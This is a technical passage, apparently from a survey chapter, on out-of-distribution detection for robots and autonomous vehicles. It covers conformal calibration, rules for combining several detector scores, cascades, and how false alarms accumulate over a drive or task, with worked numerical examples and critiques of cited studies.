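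The main weakness of a promised false-alarm rate is that it doesn't limit missed detections. A detector that ignores the camera and produces random numbers can be calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate as precisely as any other, but it will also flag only 5% of OOD inputs. Real detectors with the same false-alarm rate also differ widely in how many OOD inputs they catch, as the softmax score and the Mahalanobis distance did in Kaur and colleagues' image test.

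Calibration cannot reveal this difference because the calibration set contains only familiar inputs. Magesh and colleagues state that no theory can guarantee a detection rate without information about which OOD distributions are possible.

Engineers who have examples of unsafe situations can calibrate on them to limit missed detections instead of false alarms. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) did this in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* for warning systems for drivers and for a grasping robot, with the help of a simulator. Their guarantee limits the share of unsafe situations that occur without a warning to ε, and needs only about 1/ε examples, or about 20 for a 5% missed-detection rate. The ranking argument is the same, but it requires a new unsafe situation to be exchangeable with the collected ones, so the guarantee does not cover kinds of danger that are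 absent from the examples.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the same idea to situations a person has marked as unsafe. If the robot would reach such a situation in 20% of its runs and the warning system misses at most 10% of those runs, at most 2% of all runs end there without a warning. Engineers can reduce that figure by lowering the 10% limit, but the system may then raise more alarms during safe runs.

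## Rules for combining several scores

P-values put different detectors on one scale, but engineers need a rule that turns several p-values into one alarm. The rule affects which shifts the combined detector catches. It also affects the false-alarm rate, because the individual detectors may raise false alarms on the same familiar inputs or on different ones.

In the table below, K is the number of members, and their p-values from smallest to largest are p₍₁₎, p₍₂₎, …, p₍K₎. The standardized score zₖ is member k's raw score minus its average on familiar data, divided by its standard deviation on the same data.

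| Rule | Formula | Assumption | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-member, or smallest p-value (Tippett) | 1 − (1 − p₍₁₎)ᴷ | Independent members | One member responds strongly |
| Any-member (Bonferroni) | K × p₍₁₎ | None | The same |
| All-member | (p₍K₎)ᴷ | Independent members | Every member responds |
| Majority of three | 3p₍₂₎² − 2p₍₂₎³ | Independent members | Two respond and one is unreliable |
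| Fisher's method | −2 Σ ln pₖ, compared with a χ² distribution with 2K degrees of freedom | Independent members | Several respond moderately |
| Averaged standardized scores | Σ zₖ / √K, compared with a standard Gaussian | Independent Gaussian scores | All respond about equally |
| Learned weights | Σ wₖzₖ | Future shifts resemble the training examples | The shift is known in advance |
| Cheap detector, then a slow one | Alarm only if both flag the input | The cheap detector misses little | The slow one cannot run on every input |

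The first six formulas give a combined p-value or lead to one, so the detector can raise an alarm when that p-value is at most the target rate α. Engineers can avoid the independence assumption by treating the combined number as a new novelty score and setting its threshold on held-out familiar inputs. The ranking argument from the previous section then applies, however dependent the members are. Engineers must first choose the rule, the weights and the scaling of each member using other data.

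### Two inputs under five rules

Suppose that a car has three independent detectors and a target false-alarm rate of 5%. In light fog, input A gets p-values of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10. Input B shows a strange object in clear weather and gets 0.004, 0.60 and 0.90. These are the combined p-values:

| Rule | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Any-member | 0.059 | **0.012** |
| All-member | **0.001** | 0.73 |
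| Majority | **0.010** | 0.65 |
| Fisher's method | **0.006** | 0.056 |
| Averaged standardized scores | **0.002** | 0.26 |

Bold figures are alarms. For Fisher's method, input A has a statistic of −2 ln(0.02 × 0.06 × 0.10) = 18.1, which raises an alarm because it exceeds the 5% threshold of 12.6 for six degrees of freedom. Input B scores 12.3, just below the threshold. For averaging, A's p-values correspond to standardized scores of 2.05, 1.55 and 1.28 if the scores are Gaussian. Their sum divided by √3 is 2.82, well above the 5% threshold of 1.64. B's standardized scores are 2.65, −0.25 and −1.28. The two negative scores cancel most of the positive one, so the result is only 0.65.

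The any-member rule flags only the strange object, and the other four rules flag only the fog. Choosing a rule is therefore partly a guess about whether future shifts will affect one member strongly or several slightly.

### How dependence changes the false-alarm rate

Now suppose that each of the three members flags 1% of familiar inputs. The false-alarm rate of the combination depends on how often those flags coincide:

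| Rule | Independent | Fully dependent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-member | 2.97% | 1% | 3% |
| Majority | 0.03% | 1% | 1.5% |
| All-member | 0.0001% | 1% | 1% |

Suppose three detectors each flag 1% of familiar inputs. If their false alarms are independent, raising an alarm when any detector flags an input gives a false alarm rate of 1 − 0.99³, or about 2.97%. Requiring a majority gives 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, and requiring all three gives 0.01³, or 0.0001%. If the detectors flag exactly the same familiar inputs, every rule gives 1%. The rate for alarms raised by any detector reaches 3% if no two detectors flag the same familiar input. The majority rate can reach 1.5% if exactly two detectors flag each familiar input that causes a false alarm.

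Going from independence to full dependence changes the any-member rate by a factor of three and the all-member rate by a factor of 10,000, so wrongly assuming independence does far more harm under the all-member rule. An engineer who wanted a 1% false-alarm rate under this rule and assumed independence would let each member flag 21.5% of familiar inputs, because 0.215³ is about 0.01. If the members were actually fully dependent, the robot's false-alarm rate would be 21.5%.

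Some dependence is likely, since the members usually examine the same input and often the same network. The Bonferroni rule holds under any dependence. It divides the target false-alarm rate by the number of members, K, so for a 5% target, each of three members uses a threshold of about 1.67%. The total rate cannot exceed 5%, because the probability that at least one member raises a false alarm is never larger than the sum of their separate rates.

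If the members' thresholds stay the same, flagging an input when any member flags it gives a detection rate at least as high as the best member's. Flagging it only when all members do gives a rate no higher than the weakest member's. A later section compares the two rules in tests on robots.

### Does the smallest p-value keep the best member's power?

EncMin2L, the system with three image encoders, raises an alarm when the smallest p-value is below a threshold τ. Bhuyan proves that for any kind of OOD input:

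P(min pₖ < τ) ≥ maxₖ P(pₖ < τ)

The proof is that whenever the best member's p-value is below τ, the smallest p-value is too. He concludes that the rule detects a given shift at least as often as the member that is best at detecting it.

The inequality compares the combination and the member at the same τ, but not at the same false-alarm rate. Two independent members that each flag 5% of familiar inputs together flag 9.75%. To return to 5%, the engineer must lower each member's rate to 1 − √0.95, or 2.53%, and the best member then misses more novel inputs than it did at 5%.

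Two independent Gaussian scores show how much this costs. On familiar data, both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A shift of (3, 0) raises the mean of one score by 3 and leaves the other alone. Averaging raises an alarm when the sum of the scores divided by √2 exceeds 1.64, and the smallest p-value rule when either score exceeds 1.95. Both rules then have a false-alarm rate of 5%, and these are their detection rates:

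| Shift | Best member alone | Averaging | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 91.2% | 68.3% | 85.6% |
| (2, 2) | 63.9% | 88.2% | 76.8% |
| (1, −1) | 25.9% | 5.0% | 17.1% |

For the (3, 0) shift, the combination's detection rate is 5.6 percentage points below that of its best member. If both members kept their original 5% thresholds, the detection rate would be 91.7%, slightly above the best member's, but the false-alarm rate would be 9.75%. The claim of inheritance therefore holds at a fixed threshold but not at a fixed false-alarm rate. Consistent with this, EncMin2L's AUROC was slightly below that of the best encoder on house numbers, new classes and corruptions.

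Detection falls as engineers add members that do not respond to a novel input. With 11 independent members, one of which shifts by 3 standard deviations, the smallest p-value rule detects 67% of novel inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate, and averaging detects only 23%. If all the members flag the same familiar inputs, the engineer does not have to tighten the threshold, and the extra members do not reduce detection.

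Even so, the smallest p-value rule is a sensible choice when the shift is unknown. An engineer who had picked the wrong single detector would catch only 5% of inputs with the (3, 0) shift, no more than by chance. Averaging is better when both scores rise together, but it cannot detect the (1, −1) shift, because the sum has the same distribution as before. Magesh and colleagues use this shift to argue against adding scores without knowing how they will respond, but they acknowledge that the sum would do better than their own procedure if both scores rose by 1.

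### Fisher's method and Simes's test

Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values, so several moderately small ones can together cause an alarm. It is sensitive to dependence between members because it counts shared evidence more than once. If three members always have the same p-value, the method's 5% threshold of 12.6 is exceeded whenever that p-value is below 0.123, so the false-alarm rate is 12.3% instead of 5%.

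Simes's test takes into account both strong evidence from one member and weaker evidence from several. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and takes the smallest value of K × p₍ᵢ₎ / i over all positions i. For input A in the earlier example, the candidates are 3 × 0.02 = 0.06, 1.5 × 0.06 = 0.09 and 0.10, so the result is 0.06. If all three p-values were 0.04, the result would be 0.04, whereas Bonferroni would give 0.12.

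Haroush and colleagues compared Fisher's and Simes's tests inside image classifiers. Each layer of such a network has many channels, which respond to different visual patterns. The researchers calculated a p-value for the largest activation in each channel, combined the channels within each layer, and then combined the layers. They tested 18 pairings of network, familiar data and OOD data, and measured the average detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate:

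| Across channels | Across layers | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simes | Fisher | 96.4% |
| Fisher | Fisher | 95.3% |
| Simes | Simes | 95.3% |
| Fisher | Simes | 90.1% |

The researchers attribute this to signs of novelty spreading through many layers, which suits Fisher's method. Within a layer, only a few channels may respond, or the channels may be too strongly correlated for adding up their evidence to help much. The pattern is plausible, but the researchers picked the best pairing on the same benchmark they used to compare it with other detectors, so 96.4% may be slightly too high.

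Combining layers mattered more than the choice of test. The best version using a single layer near the end of the network detected 64.7% on average.

Haroush and colleagues rank the combined statistic against its values on familiar images instead of taking the final threshold from the χ² table. When those images are held out from training, dependence between layers does not invalidate the false-alarm rate, but it can still reduce detection. On DenseNet, a network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones, the layers' statistics were more correlated and the method sometimes did worse than a rival. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, for example, it detected 83.7% of house-number images, compared with 89.3% for the rival.

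Detectors that carry no information about a shift weaken Fisher's method by adding noise to the sum, and they weaken Simes's test by increasing the multiplier K.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a false-alarm guarantee

Magesh and colleagues wanted to combine any number of scores, however dependent, and to guarantee the false-alarm rate for the particular calibration set in use. They adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which statisticians developed for testing many hypotheses at once. For each new input, the detector does the following:

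1. It calculates a conformal p-value for each of the K scores and sorts them from smallest to largest.
2. It compares the i-th smallest p-value with the limit αi / (K × C).
3. It raises an alarm if at least one p-value is at or below its limit.

The constant C is (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K). If C were 1, the procedure would raise the same alarms as Simes's test.

The sum H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K corrects for dependence between members. To see why, we can leave ε aside for now and divide each false alarm equally among the members that contributed to it. If a member's p-value lies between limit i − 1 and limit i, at least i members contributed, so its share is at most 1/i. On familiar inputs, a p-value falls between those two limits with a probability of about α / (K × H). Multiplying this probability by 1/i and adding over all limits gives at most about α / K for each member, so the total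 false-alarm probability is at most about α, even if the members are not independent.

The factor 1 + ε allows for an unlucky calibration set, since the true false-alarm rate behind each threshold follows a Beta distribution (see the previous section). Magesh and colleagues require enough calibration data that, with probability 1 − δ, the true rates for all K² combinations of member and limit are at most 1 + ε times their intended values. When this condition holds for a calibration set, the combined false-alarm rate for that set is at most α.

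The correction for dependence lowers each limit to about a third of its uncorrected value for 11 scores, where H is 3.02. With α at 10% and ε left out, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.30%, compared with 0.91% under Bonferroni. The corrected procedure is more lenient than Bonferroni only when at least four of the 11 p-values are small, because i exceeds 3.02 only from the fourth position on. If a shift affects a single score, the simpler Bonferroni rule will detect it more often.

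Stricter limits also need more calibration data. These figures follow from the paper's conditions for a 10% false-alarm rate, 90% confidence and ε = 1:

| Procedure | Calibration inputs needed |
|---|---|
| One score | 39 |
| 11 scores, Bonferroni | 1,979 |
| 11 scores, Benjamini-Hochberg without H | 3,519 |
| 11 scores, Benjamini-Hochberg with H | 10,629 |

The correction H triples the requirement, as the row without it shows. For the last row, the strictest limit is 0.10 / (11 × 2 × 3.02), or 0.15%. The confidence condition requires at least 16 calibration scores in that extreme 0.15%, which takes about 10,600 inputs (16 / 0.0015). Choosing ε = 2 instead reduces the requirement to 5,979 inputs but makes every limit a third stricter. No robotics team could collect that many successful runs, so the guarantee is practical mainly for single images.

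#### Detection results

The researchers tested the procedure on two networks. For ResNet34, they combined 11 scores: a Mahalanobis distance from each of five layers, a Gram score from each of the same number of layers, and the energy score. A Gram score measures how far the correlations between a layer's channels fall outside the range seen in training. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, these were the detection rates at a 10% false-alarm rate:

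| OOD images | Energy | Mahalanobis, one layer | Gram, summed over layers | All 11 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 73.2% | 82.8% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| ImageNet | 76.8% | 85.5% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 81.2% | 91.0% | 95.9% | 98.0% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 80.1% | 90.0% | 95.1% | 97.7% |

The combination detected 97.0 to 98.0%, compared with 73.2 to 81.2% for energy alone. But energy was the weakest of the three baselines on this network, and the combination gained only 1 to 5 percentage points over the Gram score. Much of the gain over the Mahalanobis distance came from using more layers. The five Mahalanobis scores alone detected 96.9% of the ImageNet pictures but only 87.9% of the house numbers, so the other scores helped mainly with the house numbers.

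The benefit was clearer on DenseNet, where the detection rate of the energy score ranged from 42.4% on house numbers to 96.9% on LSUN, while that of the combination stayed between 94.6% and 97.8%. An engineer who does not know which shift to expect has good reason to prefer the combination, even though energy alone came within one percentage point of it on LSUN.

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the results were less consistent. On DenseNet, the combined Mahalanobis and Gram scores again detected less than the best individual score at a fixed false-alarm rate: they detected 70.8% of house numbers, compared with 77.9% for the Gram baseline.

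Magesh and colleagues also tried a majority rule, which they call naive averaging. It raises an alarm when at least half the scores exceed their thresholds. On ResNet34 with CIFAR-10, it detected 81.1 to 91.3% of the OOD images, compared with 97.0 to 98.0% for their own procedure. It probably detected fewer because it needed six of the 11 scores to exceed their thresholds, and different layers responded to different datasets. For example, the layer-4 scores were most useful for house numbers, while the Mahalanobis scores from layers 2, 3 and 5 were more useful for the other three sets.

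Bonferroni came much closer to Benjamini-Hochberg. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and both rules at a measured false-alarm rate of 10%, Bonferroni's detection rate was 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points lower across both networks. If an engineer instead used the limits for which the guarantee holds, the correction for dependence could erase Benjamini-Hochberg's small advantage.

The experiments do not fully test the guarantee either. The researchers took their 5,000 calibration images from the training set, which breaks the exchangeability that the guarantee assumes. The measured false-alarm rates still stayed below the guaranteed limit on both networks, with CIFAR-10 and with SVHN as the familiar data. In some cases they were well below it, which means the detector misses more novel inputs than it needs to.

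### Adding a complement at a fixed weight

A weighted sum lets engineers trust one detector more than another. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, use this to improve existing detectors on near-OOD images without retraining the classifier. Their method, PLUS, adds a new score to the standardized score of any existing detector:

S(x) = z_existing(x) + 0.5 × z_new(x)

The new score measures whether an image is typical of the class that the network predicts. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each feature vector with a few directions from a set of 6,144. For each class, Shin and Kim select the 16 directions that its training images activate most. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the predicted class, measured only in those directions. They calculate the mean and standard deviation of both scores from correctly classified validation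 images and use the weight of 0.5 everywhere.

In tests with ImageNet as the familiar data, PLUS raised the near-OOD AUROC in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven networks. On a vision transformer, for instance, it raised the AUROC of the energy score from 0.624 to 0.733, and that of MDS++, a strong version of the Mahalanobis distance, from 0.799 to 0.811.

On far-OOD images, the AUROC rose in 321 of 378 comparisons and fell in most of the others, by up to about 0.018. The losses were mostly in detectors that already did well on these images. MDS++ on the same transformer, for example, fell from 0.933 to 0.923. Close-up photographs of textures caused the most trouble. On each of two transformers, nine of the 18 detectors got worse at detecting them. Shin and Kim explain that these photographs contain no objects or scenes and so deviate little in the directions that describe a class.

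The Gaussian example shows why adding a weak second score reduces detection. Suppose a far-OOD shift raises the existing score by 3 and leaves an independent new score unchanged. Adding the new score at half weight increases the standard deviation on familiar data from 1 to √1.25, or 1.12. At a 5% false-alarm rate, detection then falls from 91.2% to 85.0%. The loss is larger with equal weights, as in the earlier table, where detection falls to 68.3%.

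When Shin and Kim varied the weight for MDS++, far-OOD performance typically peaked near 0.25, while near-OOD performance levelled off around 0.5 on two networks and kept rising on others. The right weight therefore depends on which shifts an engineer expects. Shin and Kim kept 0.5 because choosing the weight from these results would have meant tuning on OOD data.

The researchers also tested established scores in place of the new one, because adding any second detector might have helped. The new score gave a larger average near-OOD gain than the established scores on every network. Adding it to combinations of two existing detectors also improved all 714 combinations tested. This is good evidence that the score contains new information about near-OOD images, at least for ImageNet classifiers.

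The alarm threshold for a combined score depends on the correlation between the individual scores. If two standardized scores with correlation ρ are added with weights 1 and 0.5, the sum has a variance of 1.25 + ρ. For Gaussian scores, the threshold that gives a 5% false alarm rate is therefore 1.84 when they are uncorrelated and 2.47 when they are perfectly correlated. Engineers should set the threshold using combined scores measured on familiar data.

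### Multiplying scores

*Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Rakotoarivony, 2025) combines scores by multiplying them. The scores are higher for familiar inputs, so a low product indicates a novel input. Multiplying scores is equivalent to adding their logarithms, as in Fisher's method, and one very low score can make the whole product low.

The Multi-Method Ensemble multiplies scores based on the network's outputs by scores based on distances between features. It clips or rescales the features before calculating most of these scores, which usually separates familiar images from OOD ones more clearly. It also doubles the product when two classifiers, one using the logits and the other the nearest class average, agree on the label. With a vision transformer, they agreed for 90% of ImageNet images but only 43 to 66% of OOD images.

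Rakotoarivony offers a proof that multiplying scores improves detection. He defines a score's separation as its average on familiar inputs minus its average on OOD inputs. He assumes that two scores vary together at least as much on familiar inputs as on OOD ones, and concludes that the separation of their product is at least as large as that of either score.

However, a larger separation can come from the scale of the scores alone, so it does not prove that the product detects more. Multiplying any score by 10 makes the separation ten times as large but leaves the order of the inputs unchanged, so the AUROC and the detection rate stay the same. The proof itself rescales a score when its average on OOD inputs is below 1. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

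With ImageNet as the familiar data, the ensemble had the best average AUROC over four OOD datasets on both networks tested:

| Familiar data and network | Multi-Method Ensemble | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, BiT | 0.941 | 0.929 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.943 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.969 | 0.966 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.925 | 0.910 |

The ensemble improves results by a worthwhile amount on CIFAR-100 and on the convolutional network BiT. Its improvement on the transformer is negligible, and a single method, VRA, did better there on three of the four datasets. Changing the ensemble's two settings could shift its results by up to about two percentage points, more than its lead on the transformer.

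Adding another score to the finished ensemble did not help. On the transformer, adding SHE left the average AUROC at 0.943, and adding GEN lowered it to 0.937. Rakotoarivony suggests that a score without new information can make the combination worse.

### Learning the weights

If engineers know how a shift will affect the scores, they can calculate the best weights. For Gaussian scores with covariance matrix Σ, and a shift that changes their means by μ but not their covariance, the weights that give the most powerful test are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. If the scores are independent and have equal variances, each weight is proportional to the expected shift in that score's mean.

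For the (1, −1) shift in the Gaussian example, the best weights are 1 and −1, which give a detection rate of 40.9%, compared with 17.1% for the smallest p-value and 5% for averaging. But if the shift is (2, 2), these weights cancel it and the detection rate is only 5%. Learned weights can therefore do worse than equal ones when the robot meets a shift that differs from the training examples.

Researchers often learn weights from OOD examples. Haroush and colleagues describe a multi-layer Mahalanobis detector whose designers weighted the layers using logistic regression on a small part of the OOD dataset. The results were worse when the designers used adversarial images instead. Haroush and colleagues warn that such prior knowledge can bias a detector and make it perform poorly on other shifts.

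Familiar data alone can also supply weights if engineers know rules that familiar inputs should obey. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, did this for German traffic signs. They trained separate networks to recognize the class, colour and shape of a sign, and wrote a rule for each of the 43 classes, such as that a stop sign must be a red octagon. A Markov logic network assigns each rule a weight according to how well the familiar data obey it. The rule score is:

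R(x) = −Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ(x)

Here φᵢ(x) is 1 if the image satisfies rule i and 0 if it does not, so breaking a rule raises the novelty score by that rule's weight. The weight for the stop sign is about 4.89. An engineer can trace an alarm to the broken rule.

The system multiplies R(x) by the p-value of an ordinary detector. R(x) is usually negative, so a small p-value moves the product towards zero and raises the novelty score. With a deep ensemble as the ordinary detector, the AUROC rose from 0.998 to 0.999. The rules alone reached an AUROC of 0.862.

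The same experiment shows how much a common scale matters. When Kirchheim and Ortmeier used the ensemble's raw score instead of its p-value, the combination's AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.862, no better than the rules alone.

The rules also depended on using separate networks for class, colour and shape. When the three classifiers shared features, which would save computation on a vehicle, the AUROC of the rules dropped from 0.862 to 0.536, close to chance. Combining the rules with the ensemble then gave 0.989, slightly below the 0.991 of the ensemble alone. Shared features presumably made the classifiers' mistakes coincide, so that a wrong class often came with a matching wrong colour and shape and broke no rule.

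### A cheap detector that calls a slower one

Running every detector in a combination on every input may take too long. The mixture of eight scores in the BROAD tests, for example, would be too slow on many robots. A cascade can save time by running a fast detector on every input and a slower one only on inputs that look suspicious.

A cascade that raises an alarm only when both detectors flag the input is an all-member rule. Its false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that the fast detector forwards, multiplied by the share of those forwarded inputs that the slow detector flags. The detection rate is the same product for OOD inputs.

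Suppose the fast detector takes 1 ms and the slow one takes 100 ms. The fast detector forwards 10% of familiar inputs and 90% of OOD inputs to the slow one. Of the forwarded inputs, the slow detector flags 20% of the familiar ones and 80% of the OOD ones. The false-alarm rate is then 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%, and the detection rate is 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%. On familiar inputs, the average time is 1 + 0.10 × 100 = 11 ms, compared with 101 ms for running both detectors on every input.

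In a cascade, the slow detector cannot recover the 10% of OOD inputs that the fast one accepts. Engineers should therefore set the fast detector's threshold low and use the slow one to remove false alarms. A cascade is a poor choice if the fast detector consistently misses a shift that matters, however good the slow one is.

The time saved also shrinks when conditions change. If a car drives into fog and every image is OOD, the fast detector forwards 90% of them to the slow detector, and the average time per image rises to 91 ms. The car's computer must still be fast enough to run the slow detector on nearly every image, or alarms will come late in these conditions.

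To calibrate the whole cascade, engineers can give each forwarded input its slow score and every other input the lowest possible score. They then set the slow detector's threshold with the conformal formula, using all the calibration inputs. The false-alarm guarantee then applies to the whole cascade, even if the two detectors are dependent.

Engineers can also give the fast detector two thresholds. The system accepts inputs that score below the lower threshold and immediately raises an alarm for those above the upper one. It uses the slow detector only for scores in between. The system can therefore respond quickly to obvious novelty, such as a covered camera, but the fast detector's immediate false alarms add to the total false alarm rate.

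## False alarms over a whole drive or task

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds low, but it applies to a single decision. A car that checks ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so even a small rate adds up:

| False-alarm rate per image | Familiar images flagged per hour |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 |
| 1% | 360 |
| 0.1% | 36 |
| 0.000028% | 0.01, or one in a hundred hours |

An engineer who wants at most one flagged image per hundred hours therefore needs a rate of about 3 in 10 million. To guarantee that rate with the conformal formula, the engineer would need about 3.6 million calibration images, or a hundred hours of driving, even if every image were independent of the others. To then confirm with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one per hundred hours, the engineer would need about 300 hours of driving without a false alarm, assuming false alarms arrive independently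 at a steady rate. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested its monitor on about 50 minutes of recorded driving, which is too little to measure even a rate of one false alarm per hour.

Published rates can also cover different lengths of time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tests alarms that predict when a driver will take over from the car's automation. With a 5% target for each short interval, the alarm flagged 5.3% of intervals but 10.0% of the longer windows that contained them, and neither figure is a rate per hour of driving.

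### Why false alarms come in bursts

Consecutive images show nearly the same scene, so a detector that flags one familiar image will probably flag the next. *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) describes a typical case from Vanderbilt University's tests on simulated cars. The autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign poorly, and the p-values stayed low until the car had passed it. A sign in view for one second can produce ten flagged images, which a driver would experience as one false alarm.

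There are therefore fewer separate alarms than flagged images. If bursts last five images on average, 36 flagged images an hour make about seven alarms.

Correlation also makes a calibration set less informative than its size suggests. Suppose that after flagging a familiar image, the detector flags the next one with a probability of 80%, which gives bursts of five images on average. If ρ is the correlation between neighbouring flags, here about 0.8, then n images determine the false-alarm rate about as precisely as this number of independent images:

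n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

An hour of driving, or 36,000 images, is then worth about 4,000 independent ones.

This correction covers only short-term correlation. In the three Vanderbilt tests, the correlation between novelty scores fell below 0.1 after six to nine images, or roughly half a second to a second. But all the images from one drive share the weather, the route and the state of the camera. More images from that drive provide little information about later drives, so the number of separate drives can matter more than the number of images.

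### Waiting for three flagged images

A simple way to remove isolated false alarms is to raise an alarm only after several flagged images in a row. Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of familiar images and the car raises one alarm for each run of flagged images that is long enough. In the correlated case, an image that follows a flagged one has an 80% chance of being flagged too.

| Rule | Independent images | Correlated images |
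|---|---|---|
| One flagged image | 36 alarms per hour | 7.2 alarms per hour |
| Three in a row | One alarm in about 28,000 hours | 4.6 alarms per hour |

When images are correlated, the rule removes only about a third of the false alarms, because 64% of bursts (0.8²) reach a third image. If the images were independent, the probability of flagging three particular images would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, and false alarms would almost disappear. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore expect over 100,000 times fewer false alarms than the car raises.

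Waiting for the third flagged image delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. To reach one false alarm per hundred hours with the correlated images, the car would have to wait for 31 flagged images in a row, which would delay the alarm by three seconds, or 42 metres.

These delays apply only if the detector flags every unfamiliar image. If it flags each one with a 60% chance, independently of the others, the average wait is 1.7 images for a single flag and 9.1 for three in a row. Requiring three in a row therefore adds about 10 metres instead of 2.8.

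*LSRE* (2025), a study of risk detection in simulated driving, tested a filter with hysteresis, which makes an alarm harder to start and to end than a single threshold does. Over 30 minutes of normal driving, the filter cut the share of flagged images from 8.29% to 0.98%. At ten images a second, that would still be about 350 flagged images an hour.

### Calibrating on each run's highest score

Engineers can avoid the problem of correlated images by treating a whole drive or task as one data point, as Huang and colleagues did for their surgical robot. This means keeping only the highest score from each calibration run and applying the conformal formula to these scores. The robot then raises an alarm as soon as a score exceeds the resulting threshold.

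If the runs are exchangeable, the probability that a new successful run contains any false alarm is at most α. Correlation within a run does not affect this bound, because the ranking argument uses only one number per run. However, the bound does not limit how many false alarms a run contains once it has one. It also does not reduce how much driving engineers need. A 1% limit on hour-long drives requires at least 99 calibration drives, which is again about a hundred hours.

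The method adds no waiting time, but it can still delay alarms because the threshold has to exceed the highest score of nearly every successful run. A failure that raises the score only moderately may go unnoticed until it gets worse.

The runs must also be of similar length, because a longer run has more chances to produce a high score. In one set of simulated robot-arm tasks in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026), every failed run lasted until the time limit. A detector that measured only elapsed time would have caught every failure with a false-alarm rate of 10.1%. When the researchers compared runs of the same task only up to the length of the shortest one, this detector's AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance.

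Jadhav and colleagues also adjust the threshold after each successful run. With a target of 10% and scores between 0 and 1, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. After N successful runs, the share with false alarms is within 21/N of the target, even if the runs are not exchangeable. This margin is about two percentage points after 1,000 runs but 21 points after 100, which is a very weak guarantee. The method also requires knowing whether a run would have succeeded, which is difficult to determine if every alarm stops the run.

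### FAIL-Detect's changing threshold

A robot arm's novelty score may normally be high while it grasps an object and low while it moves through empty space. A constant threshold must allow for the grasp, so it is too lenient for the rest of the run. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, address this with FAIL-Detect, which uses a time-varying conformal band, a threshold that follows the usual course of the score:

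1. They split the successful calibration runs into two groups, A and B.
2. From group A, they calculate the average score μₜ at each time step t and a width wₜ. In most tests, wₜ is larger at moments when the scores vary more.
3. For each run in group B, they find the largest value of (score − μₜ) / wₜ over the whole run.
4. They take the 95th percentile of these values, h, and set the threshold at μₜ + h × wₜ.

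Römer and colleagues' method, described earlier, uses the same idea. Because step 3 keeps one number per run, the 5% false-alarm target applies to the whole run, not to each time step. The band adds no waiting time and can raise alarms earlier than a constant threshold.

Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with STAC, which measures whether a robot's successive plans agree. On a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg, successful runs took 151 steps on average, but with STAC's original constant threshold the average alarm came at step 352. With the time-varying band, it came at step 119. The band brought alarms forward in all eight test settings but improved accuracy in only five.

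FAIL-Detect's own best score, logpZO, uses a network that turns familiar observations into something like random noise. If the output has larger values than such noise normally would, the observation is probably unfamiliar. The paper compares logpZO with eight other scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages are somewhat optimistic because an engineer would have to choose one score before seeing the results.

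The 5% target is also less certain to be met on the real robot, because only 12 to 23 successful runs were available for step 4. In most settings, that was fewer than the 19 needed to guarantee 5%. In simulation with the faster policy, 523 to 693 were available.

A guarantee on the false-alarm rate for familiar runs does not extend to new tasks, and failure detection can also be worse on them. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested logpZO on 600 simulated runs of a different robot policy, scoring each run by its highest logpZO score. The AUROC was 0.904 when the detector had trained on all six tasks, but averaged 0.634 on tasks left out of its training.

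### Sliding windows and CODiT

A sliding window combines the latest w images into one score and moves forward one image at a time. It smooths out brief disturbances, but a gradual or weak change may go undetected until most of the window is unfamiliar. Filling a window of 16 images at ten a second takes 1.5 seconds, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 21 metres, though a strong change can raise the alarm sooner. FIPER, a detector for robot arms, also uses windows.

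A window can also reveal changes that no single image shows, such as a camera freezing. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector designed for such cases. For each window of 16 images, the detector chooses at random whether to double the speed, shuffle the images, reverse all of them, reverse only the second half, or leave them alone. A network trained on familiar driving then predicts which option was chosen. The novelty score is the network's error, which should be higher when the movement is unfamiliar.

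CODiT repeats this 20 times for each window, calculates a p-value each time and combines the p-values with Fisher's method. It takes only one calibration window from each recorded drive to keep the windows independent. The main test had 13 calibration drives, so no single p-value could be as low as 5%, but the combined p-value could.

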